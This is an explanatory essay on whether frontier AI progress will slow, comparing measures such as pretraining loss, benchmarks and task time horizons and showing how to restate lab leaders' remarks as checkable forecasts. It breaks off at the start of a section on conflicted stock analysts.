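# Will AI progress slow? How to weigh lab leaders' public statements against technical evidence

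## What the dispute is about and what "slowing" can mean

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models have improved fast for several years, and executives, scientists, critics and investors disagree in public about whether the improvement will slow. Large investments depend on the answer. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expects spending on AI data centres to reach $2.9 trillion by 2028. He also cites a warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that many of the people investing expect advances to continue at about the current pace. American limits on selling advanced chips to China rely on a similar expectation, that AI systems will keep growing in size, as Time noted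 in November 2024.

Some of the disagreement is about words. People who argue about "progress" may have different measurements in mind, and "slowing" can mean either that labs cannot go faster or that they have decided not to. Telling these two meanings apart requires a rough knowledge of how a lab builds a model.

### How labs build a frontier model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of one). In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the lab runs the model over a very large dataset. At each position, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. The model picks up grammar, chemistry and whatever else helps it predict, without being taught them directly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity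 and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a good predictor of text can also compress it, and treats most later techniques as ways of drawing out abilities the pretrained model already has.

Labs put so much money into this stage because its results were predictable. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that more data and computing power improved models by amounts a formula could predict. In 2020 OpenAI named such formulas "scaling laws". They relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

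Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. For a mathematics problem, the program can check the final answer. Pachocki has said that this works best where right and wrong are clear, while human scoring can handle messier tasks but is harder to scale up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*. He also doubts that pretraining and RL are really separate stages, because a reasoning model builds on what pretraining gave it. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that more computing power improved results in RL much as it had in pretraining.

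The third source of improvement is inference compute, the computing power a model uses when someone runs it. A model can write out intermediate steps, drop an approach that fails and try another before it answers. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first major model built to do this. Fast Company's *How OpenAI’s Jerry Tworek found a new way forward* (2024) explains that o1 answers more slowly than its predecessors and costs more to use. The article also reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had by then left, thought just making models bigger no longer brought the gains it once had. Jerry Tworek, who led the work on o1, said that labs can scale several different things. Both can be right, since Sutskever was talking only about pretraining, which is one part of the process Tworek had in mind.

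### Four things that people call progress

Pretraining loss is the measure closest to the machinery. It is the average, over a body of text that the model has not seen, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the model's probability for token x_i, given everything before it. Lower values of this quantity, also called log-perplexity, are better. On OpenAI's main evaluation dataset, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the company's latest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the usual convention, the model's typical probability for the correct token (a geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 40%, and then to about 45% or more. OpenAI links a loss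 of 0.99 with fluent conversation and a loss below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, though the numerical change looks small. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

The shape of a loss curve is therefore easy to misread. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects visible gains to shrink as models approach that floor, while each small gain brings a larger jump in ability. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the measure's weaknesses. Companies are also hard to compare because labs split text into tokens differently and train on different data, and both choices change the number, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

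Most news stories report ability on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% within a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Scores can't rise above 100%, so the curve for any single benchmark must eventually flatten, even if the models keep improving. To get around this, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

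Another measure is the "time horizon" reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that charts of this kind badly overstate what models manage in real research, and OpenAI's internal figures give him some support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR had already put the time horizon of one Anthropic model at 16 hours or more. The two figures do not conflict, because the tasks and the models differ. OpenAI's figure had also doubled from 23% in March, so even the less favorable measure was rising quickly.

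Economic use, meaning how much people and firms do with AI and what they pay for it, can lag far behind ability. The same Stanford index that recorded the jump on SWE-bench found that the use of AI agents was still in single-digit percentages in nearly every business department. Ordinary users may also have no need for the extra ability. A year of progress in programming does not make a model much better at suggesting films, for example, and Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI had found the average ChatGPT user largely indifferent to improvements in its models.

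The following figures, invented for illustration, show how the four measures can come apart.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark, % correct | 35 | 60 | 85 | 95 |
| Length of task completed half the time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Customers' yearly spending | $10bn | $20bn | $30bn | $40bn |

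An expert who follows pretraining can truthfully say that progress has stopped, while one who sees task length double, then triple, then quadruple can truthfully say that it is speeding up. Even a single row can support different conclusions. The benchmark score gains 25 points, 25 again and then only 10, which looks like a slowdown, but the share of wrong answers falls from 65% to 40% to 15% to 5%, a steeper proportional drop each year. Spending grows by $10 billion every year, but its growth rate falls from 100% to 33%.

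The two measures have diverged in much this way for real models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904 and the later o3 has 0.902, yet their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. These numbers appear in a December 4, 2026 post by Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* summarises in Chinese. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876, but its AECI score is lower, at 137. Researchers outside the labs had noticed the same thing without seeing loss figures. Leading systems went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, during the first ten months of 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report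 can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) observed that gains of this kind had come largely without larger training runs.

### Technical and deliberate slowdowns

A technical slowdown happens when methods, data, computing power or money run short. A deliberate slowdown, or pacing, happens when labs or governments choose to go more slowly. The idea of a deliberate slowdown predates the present argument. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest systems.

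In autumn 2026, headlines about an AI "slowdown" mostly referred to a deliberate one rather than one forced by technical limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) covers a quarrel over regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He called for a slowdown because he did not expect progress to slow by itself, so such headlines count against the idea that the technology is running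 out of room.

Claims of a technical slowdown persisted. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that Stanford's long-running AI100 study concluded in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits and that AI was "not yet paying its way". The first claim is about technical progress and the second is about economic returns, so evidence for the second does little to support the first.

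Readers can also easily mistake a recommendation for a forecast. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "a good time to slow down". Matt Swalley, of the data-storage company Vdura, said he did not see AI "slowing down very much", because the labs are in a race. Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026) presents the two views as opposed, but Altman was recommending that labs slow down, while Swalley was predicting that little slowing would happen.

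To outsiders, the two kinds of slowdown can look the same. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until methods for monitoring AI reach a set milestone. If they did, the loss curve would flatten because of the agreement, and an observer unaware of it might think developers had reached a technical limit. Meanwhile, the models could keep improving. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic replied that a cap on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of RL.

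### The argument since 2022

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned since 2022 that building ever-larger models could "hit a wall". In late 2024 several news organisations reported that the newest large training runs had disappointed the labs, and Altman answered that "there is no wall". OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and called it a "significant leap" (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). Many users found it underwhelming, and talk of a wall revived until Google's Gemini 3 models restored some confidence that November. Over the same year METR's time horizon for the best model it had tested rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes, by Transformer's account. In 2026 the debate turned to whether to slow AI development deliberately, as Amodei and others said that progress was accelerating and asked for pacing. In November METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company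 was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That month Amodei again rejected a halt and proposed legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

The people quoted in these episodes speak from different positions. Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia are executives. Huang disagreed with the September call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Pachocki and Kaplan are staff scientists. Sutskever and Jacob Coxon speak as former employees. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after warning that labs were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Marcus is the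 best-known academic critic. Bengio, also an academic, said in one interview that a wall was a clear possibility but unlikely. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said in 2024 that more computing power no longer produced the same improvement. METR and Epoch AI are outside evaluators that measure other organisations' models.

The first step in judging a lab leader's remark about slowing is to restate it as a forecast that can turn out true or false. The next is to ask what the speaker gains from being believed, what the speaker knows that others don't, and how accurate earlier predictions from lab leaders, surveys and forecasting tournaments have been. Then come the technical measures and the possible limits on compute, data and methods, with the 2024 claims that AI progress had hit a wall as a test case. The last step is to combine the statements and the evidence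 into a single probability.

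## Turning a public remark into a forecast that can be checked

Most public remarks about the pace of AI can't turn out false as they stand. The speaker leaves out the date or the measure, or both, and listeners fill the gap with what they already expected. Restating a remark means filling the gap in writing, where other people can see the choices and argue with them. The steps are:

1. Find the original words, in a transcript or recording if there is one, and the question the speaker was answering.
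2. Note the quantity the speaker had in mind (test scores, lines of code, revenue), the date, the stated confidence and any condition. Where the speaker gave none, write "none".
3. Write a resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the forecast came true. A stranger who never heard the remark should be able to apply it.
4. List the other things the speaker could reasonably have meant.
5. Write down what each reading predicts, and look for places where the predictions differ.

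Each reading needs its own criterion, so a short remark can produce several forecasts.

### Two remarks that sound like a slowdown

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was surprised how few people recognised "how close we are to the end of the exponential". In the transcript Patel published, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the "end" is the point at which AI becomes what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel understood him this way too, and asked why he thought it was one year off and not ten. A listener could easily mistake the remark for a prediction that fast growth is about to stop. But when Patel asked what had changed most in the three years since their last interview, Amodei answered that the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. He added that pretraining was still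 bringing gains and that RL now showed the same pattern.

Amodei then put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90%, and described his hunch that it would take one to three years as "more like a 50/50 thing". Later in the conversation he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%", so the record should include both answers. His 90% already allowed for events that could cause a long delay, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, so a miss would still count if one of them caused it.

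The criterion is harder to set. Amodei said that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed, which is too vague to settle a bet. Patel proposed a narrower test when he asked how long it would be before he was equally happy with a human video editor who had worked with him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei again answered one to three years, and anyone can check that answer by asking Patel in February 2029.

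Amodei does make one forecast of slower growth in the interview. He guessed that Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, would grow somewhat more slowly in 2026. Someone looking for evidence that he expected a slowdown would do better to quote that forecast, provided they also said it was about revenue.

Pachocki's remark came two months later, on a press call for the release of GPT-5.5. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* also mentions the big leaps he promised, but a reader who stops halfway will see only a complaint about stagnation. Kim quotes him at greater length in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Pachocki expected "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", said he would "definitely expect" the pace to keep increasing, and only then added that "the last few years have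 been surprisingly slow". He may have meant slow compared with his earlier hopes or with what was coming, but either way he was predicting acceleration.

Pachocki's remark is quoted with both "the last two years" and "the last few years". *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5* and Natural 20's *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been* (2026) quote him as saying "the last two years". The difference matters because a forecast that the pace will increase has to be compared with an earlier pace. The two years before April 2026 include all the reasoning models from o1 onwards, while "the last few years" could also include GPT-4. Without a recording, it is sensible to test the forecast against both periods.

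Pachocki didn't say how long the medium term was. He was more specific in a podcast that spring, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. The interviewer reminded him that OpenAI was aiming for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki said the company was on track. Asked how he would know that a system had reached intern level, he said he would look at how long it could work alone and how specific its instructions had to be. He set no threshold for either, so people could agree on everything OpenAI's systems did in September and still disagree about whether the company had hit its target.

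That September, Pachocki also argued that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) well enough to continue at full speed, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* in The Next Web. This was a recommendation, so it doesn't conflict with his April forecast.

### Remarks that fit every outcome

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called people who see a slowdown "fatally miscalibrated". Forecasters are well calibrated when the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In that sense, Clark was criticising other people's probabilities without offering any of his own. He may have meant that progress will stay fast, or that the doubters don't know what current models can do. He used the word in the second way in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, where he said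 that anyone who had last tried a language model in November was by then "wildly miscalibrated". Researchers could test the second claim by asking people who see a slowdown to guess the newest models' scores, then comparing those guesses with everyone else's.

If Clark was talking about the future, his remark needs a date, and he gave one on another occasion. Willison (2025), in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, quotes him as expecting "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's definition, which Patel read out to Amodei, includes intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners. This forecast can supply a deadline for the remark, but anyone using it should note that it comes from a separate statement. It also tests a slightly different claim. If models improved very fast for two years but were still short of Nobel level in spring 2027, Clark would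 have been wrong about the deadline but right that there was no slowdown.

Altman's remark is harder to turn into a forecast that can be checked. In a post dated January 4, 2025, reproduced in the newsletter The Current, he offered a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." The singularity usually means the point at which technology advances beyond human control or prediction. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025), Altman suggested a few minutes later that the story was about either the idea that people live in a computer simulation or the impossibility of knowing when an AI takeoff really begins. He added that he liked how it "works in a lot of other ways too".

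Sixteen days later, Altman was trying to calm people down. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, reports a viral rumour that OpenAI had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Altman replied that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told fans to cut their expectations "100x". His statement about the next month is a proper forecast because it has a deadline. The "100x" can't be measured, since expectations have no unit. Altman had nothing to retract, even though the two posts sound like a change of mind, because his six-word story had not committed him to any claim.

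Altman later wrote that the takeoff had started, in a June 2025 essay covered by McKay in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*. In July 2026 he went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, put this to Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed. Jackson thinks a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, expected humans and computers to merge around 2045. Altman imagines a gradual change during which ordinary life continues, so nearly any new ability can count as a sign of it. Because the three men define the singularity differently, they could watch the same events and still disagree about whether it had happened.

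Written out as forecasts, the four remarks look like this. The criteria are suggestions, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

| Speaker | Possible reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Growth in ability is about to stop | ECI scores and time horizons flatten during 2026 | Both rise as fast as in 2025 |
| Amodei | AI will soon match experts at nearly everything | An even chance that Patel has no preference for a human editor by February 2029 | He still prefers the human (weak evidence, given the 50/50 hunch) |
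| Pachocki | Progress will speed up | The best ECI score rises faster in the year after April 2026 than in the years before | It rises no faster |
| Clark | Doubters don't know current models | They guess the newest models' scores too low | They guess as well as other people |
| Clark | Progress will stay fast | "Powerful AI" by early 2027 (borrowed) | No such system by then (weak evidence of a slowdown) |
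| Altman | The singularity is near, or has begun | Nothing definite | Nothing |

A remark that fits every outcome supports no forecast and should barely change anyone's estimate. How much a remark should change an estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the remark if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reader in January 2025 gives a 30% chance that AI progress will slow within a year. Say there was a 55% chance that Altman would post something like his six words if a slowdown was coming, and a 60% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 55/60, or about 0.92, and the reader's estimate should drop from 30% to about 28%. If he was equally likely to post them in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the estimate shouldn't change.

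The ratio is always specific to one claim. Altman's January 20 denial was useful evidence about whether OpenAI had a secret AGI, but almost no evidence about whether progress would slow. His late 2024 statement that "there is no wall" did at least contradict other people's claims, though he gave no measure or date.

Sober remarks can be as uninformative as excited ones. A few days before Altman's denial, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complained on social media of "vague AI hype." Nolan quotes him as adding that there were good reasons for optimism about further progress and that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Brown could have written this whether progress was fast or stalled.

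### What people hear in "likely"

Speakers who express a degree of confidence mostly use words rather than probabilities. Altman, for example, has said it is possible that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, will arrive "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days is about five and a half years, and five thousand is nearly fourteen. The word "possible" is even vaguer, since it fits any probability above zero.

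Sherman Kent of the CIA ran into this problem in 1951. His office had told the American government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put the same question to the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him. Each had a different figure in mind, from 20% to 80%, so they had agreed on the wording without agreeing on whether an attack was likely.

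Kent drew up a table that assigned odds to words. "Probable" stood for about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" for about 93%, give or take 6. A later survey, reported by Wark in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms. *Quantifying the qualities of language* describes an early study in which even a small group of professional airmen differed widely over what such terms meant. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews conclude that each person interprets these words fairly consistently, but that interpretations differ a good deal from person to person.

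Official definitions of "likely" differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that the word means 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether a published definition helps. They showed 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

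With the words alone, the average overlap was 32%. It rose to 66% when the official range followed the phrase in brackets. Putting the numbers behind a link, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference. Wintle and colleagues set out to extend an earlier experiment by Budescu and colleagues, which used sentences from climate reports. In that experiment, readers' interpretations agreed with the official meaning 27% of the time when the definitions were behind a link and 40% when they were in the sentence. People opened the link only about one time in eight.

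Anyone restating a remark can use the format that worked, which puts a probability range beside the speaker's phrase. Pachocki's "definitely expect" might become "definitely expect (80–97%)". A reader who disagrees with the range can then say so and check whether a different one would change the conclusion.

### How remarks change in the retelling

Amodei's phrase "the end of the exponential" lost its original meaning when people summarised it. Video Highlight's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* summarises his point as how close AI is to "the limits of exponential growth". *AI's Exponential End and Future Risks*, an AI-written summary posted by lzwjava, says he believes the phase of rapid capability growth is nearly over. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, which goes through the conversation point by point, treats the phrase as a claim about timelines.

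A short video clip would mislead in the same way, even if every word in it were genuine. Amodei used the phrase in his first answer, but the 90% figure comes more than twelve minutes into the recording and the 50/50 hunch more than half an hour in. A one-minute clip of the phrase would leave out both.

The coverage of Pachocki was less accurate. OnMSFT reported his promise of large improvements, but it also said he had noted that recent progress showed how quickly the field was evolving. He had in fact called recent progress "surprisingly slow". The writer may have found that phrase hard to reconcile with a cheerful product launch and changed it to fit.

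Even careful writers have simplified Kent's story, though harmlessly. *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018) quotes a version by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in which Kent realised that the solution was to use numbers. In his own essay, Kent proposed a table that attached odds to a fixed set of words. He gave up on having it printed in every estimate because too many colleagues resisted.

Anonymous leaks are harder to turn into forecasts that can be checked, because there may be no original words to find. The January 2025 rumour that OpenAI already had AGI can at least be traced through posts. OpenAI employees had posted teasers about their new reasoning models. A writer known as Gwern Branwen then suggested that the company might have crossed the threshold to AI that improves itself, and his post helped to spread the rumour. The rumour could have spread this way even if nobody lied.

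Readers can't trace the steps like this with most leaks, but they can ask whether the unnamed person had seen test results or only heard about them, and which model and test were involved. Reports of "disappointing" results, like those behind the 2024 stories that AI had hit a wall, need particular care, because a model can fall short of its makers' hopes and still be a large improvement.

Sometimes insiders publicly distort a claim themselves. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes an example involving the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them still unsolved. On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised GPT-5 as "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had "solved" one of the problems by realising that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark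 Sellke followed with ten more problems that had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

The wording had changed from "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website with the list, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had located existing papers that he had missed. The Decoder also pointed out that "found solutions" can mean either working an answer out or looking it up. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI employees who had spread it apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Bubeck wrote that his own posts had caused "unnecessary confusion", as Marcus recorded in an update to his criticism.

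A written criterion such as "GPT-5 has proved a result that nobody had proved before" would have caught the mistake, because someone would have had to check the claim against the literature before posting, and it was false. The criterion also shows how little the withdrawal implied about future progress. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the mistake as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Less than three months later, two young enthusiasts used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem from 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes both results.

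Quanta Magazine also reports that the same two enthusiasts had announced a different solution on Christmas morning, then learned within hours that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. So people can make this kind of error without commercial pressure. A team led by Google DeepMind avoided it in January by counting new solutions separately from old ones that people had forgotten. Out of 700 conjectures listed as open, the team reported four new solutions and nine forgotten ones.

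### Whether precision puts words in a speaker's mouth

Kent called the colleagues who objected to his approach the "poets". One of them told him that he was using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The objection has some merit, because a person thinking aloud on a podcast may have no probability in mind, and it is unfair for a critic to supply one and then mark it wrong.

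Amodei told Patel that in 2025 he had predicted AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months, and that people took him to mean companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He then went through the stages in between, which include AI writing all the code and AI doing 90% of an engineer's whole job. His listeners had confused the share of code written by AI with the share of engineers no longer needed, and a written restatement of the forecast would have exposed the mistake. Amodei also told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. A criterion fixed in advance would have helped his critics too, by specifying how many places were enough.

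To be fair to the speaker, the restated forecast should appear beside the quotation, never inside quotation marks, because someone else wrote it. If a remark has several plausible readings, a critic should show that even the most charitable one failed before calling the speaker wrong. If the speaker gave no odds, that entry can stay blank. Kent himself wanted to reserve the word "possible", without a modifier, for cases in which the evidence supports no odds.

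The best way to get a forecast that can be checked is to ask the speaker for one. When Patel pressed Amodei for a year in which an AI could replace his video editor, Amodei gave a range, said how sure he was of it, and separated it from the ten-year forecast he felt much surer about. If journalists asked executives more questions like that, readers would have much less to infer.

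## What the speaker gains from being believed

Patel can check Amodei's answer about the video editor in February 2029. Until then, readers have to decide how much to trust the head of a company that sells AI and needs investors to believe in it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s. Their results matter even when nobody is lying, and they apply to critics and short sellers as much as to executives.

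### Why cheap talk tells a listener so little

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one person knows a fact and sends a message about it to a second person, who reads it and acts. The two want slightly different results.

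Suppose a lab chief knows how much the company's models will improve next year, on a scale from 0 to 100. An investor considers every value equally likely. The investor wants to put in an amount that matches the true figure, while the chief wants the investor to put in an amount that matches a figure 10 points higher. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual investment and the one they want.

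Exact numbers would soon become meaningless if the investor believed them. A chief who knew the figure was 40 would say 50, the investor would learn to subtract 10, and the chief would then add 20. Vaguer claims can still be informative. Suppose the chief says "modest" for anything from 0 to 30 and "large" for anything above. The investor acts on the middle of the range, which is 15 for "modest" and 65 for "large". A chief who knows the figure is 20 wants the investor to act on 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so exaggerating would backfire. The cutoff is 30 because a chief who knows the figure is 30 wants the investor to act on 40, exactly halfway between 15 and 65.

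If the chief's bias is b points, N different messages can survive only when

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 100$$

The speaker can tell the investor less as their interests move further apart. A bias of 1 point allows up to seven messages, 5 points allows three, and 10 points allows two. At 25 points or more, only one message is possible, so the investor learns nothing.

Of the two surviving messages in the example, "modest" narrows the possibilities to a range of 30 points, while "large" leaves a range of 70. Listeners therefore learn more from a speaker who wants to sound impressive when that speaker says "modest".

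Lab leaders speak repeatedly, so a bad forecast can hurt them later, and they speak to several audiences at once. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can sometimes make a speaker more believable. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports Amodei's prediction that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Investors might like that prediction, but voters and regulators hear it too, and they can respond with taxes or limits.

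### Claims that cost the speaker something

A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker if people believed it. American courts sometimes admit second-hand testimony about such statements, on the theory that people rarely harm themselves by saying something they think is false.

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that progress is about to slow. If it is, there is a 90% chance that a particular lab chief will deny it and a 10% chance that the chief will admit it. If it isn't, those chances are 99% and 1%. A denial is then weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90/99, and should lower the reader's estimate only from 30% to 28%. An admission is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 10, and should raise the estimate from 30% to 81%.

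Investors are a useful example because their positions are often public. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote that "nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments" now proposed for the coming decade, according to Landymore. Cahn was describing what the investments need, not forecasting that AGI would arrive. If he is right, anyone who has already invested would stand to lose money by saying publicly that AGI is far off. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks the stakes are lower, since AI could transform advertising, search and software without reaching AGI.

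Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, has bet against AI stocks. He holds put options that gain value if those stocks fall, so he would probably make money if many people believed that models had stopped improving. Yet Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic’s IPO Filing Changes Nothing* quotes him telling a reader that "the tech is improving" and that he had "never said that LLMs would stop improving" (LLMs are large language models). He gives up fairly little by conceding this, because his bet depends on debt and demand for chips. He has also said that if the spending stops or slows, "it all comes apart".

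| Speaker | Claims that pay | Claims that would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lab chief raising money | Progress will stay fast and this lab will lead it | The latest big training run disappointed us |
| Staff scientist | My line of research is the one that works | My employer's method has stalled, or its safety work is inadequate |
| Founder of a rival approach | Language models are near their limit | Language models will get there without us |
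| Academic critic | The limits I predicted have appeared | A model now does what I said it couldn't |
| Chip seller | Demand for computing power will keep growing | Labs can get the same results with far fewer chips |
| Investor who gains if AI stocks rise | AI will earn back the money spent on it | The data centres won't pay for themselves |
| Investor who gains if they fall | The spending is about to collapse | Revenue will cover the debts |
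| Safety evaluator | Models are getting dangerous and need outside testing | Models are weaker than we warned, or our tests no longer work |

A speaker who is believed can gain reputation, funding and influence as well as money. These gains change when the speaker changes jobs, so the date of a claim matters. Yann LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that making language models bigger would not be enough to produce human-level AI, as Barfield (2025) reports in *Startups and academics clash*. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on such models. He has since founded a company to develop "world models", which learn from physical data as well as text. The claim now helps him raise money, but he made it when it was awkward for his employer, so the new motive can't fully explain it. However, he already favoured the alternative as a researcher, which gave him some stake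 in being right.

### What happened when stock analysts had a conflict of interest

Finance offers a large natural test of how much experts with a stake in the matter mislead. Analysts at investment banks publish advice to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, and their banks earn fees from many of those companies. Independent research firms publish the same kind of advice but don't earn those fees.

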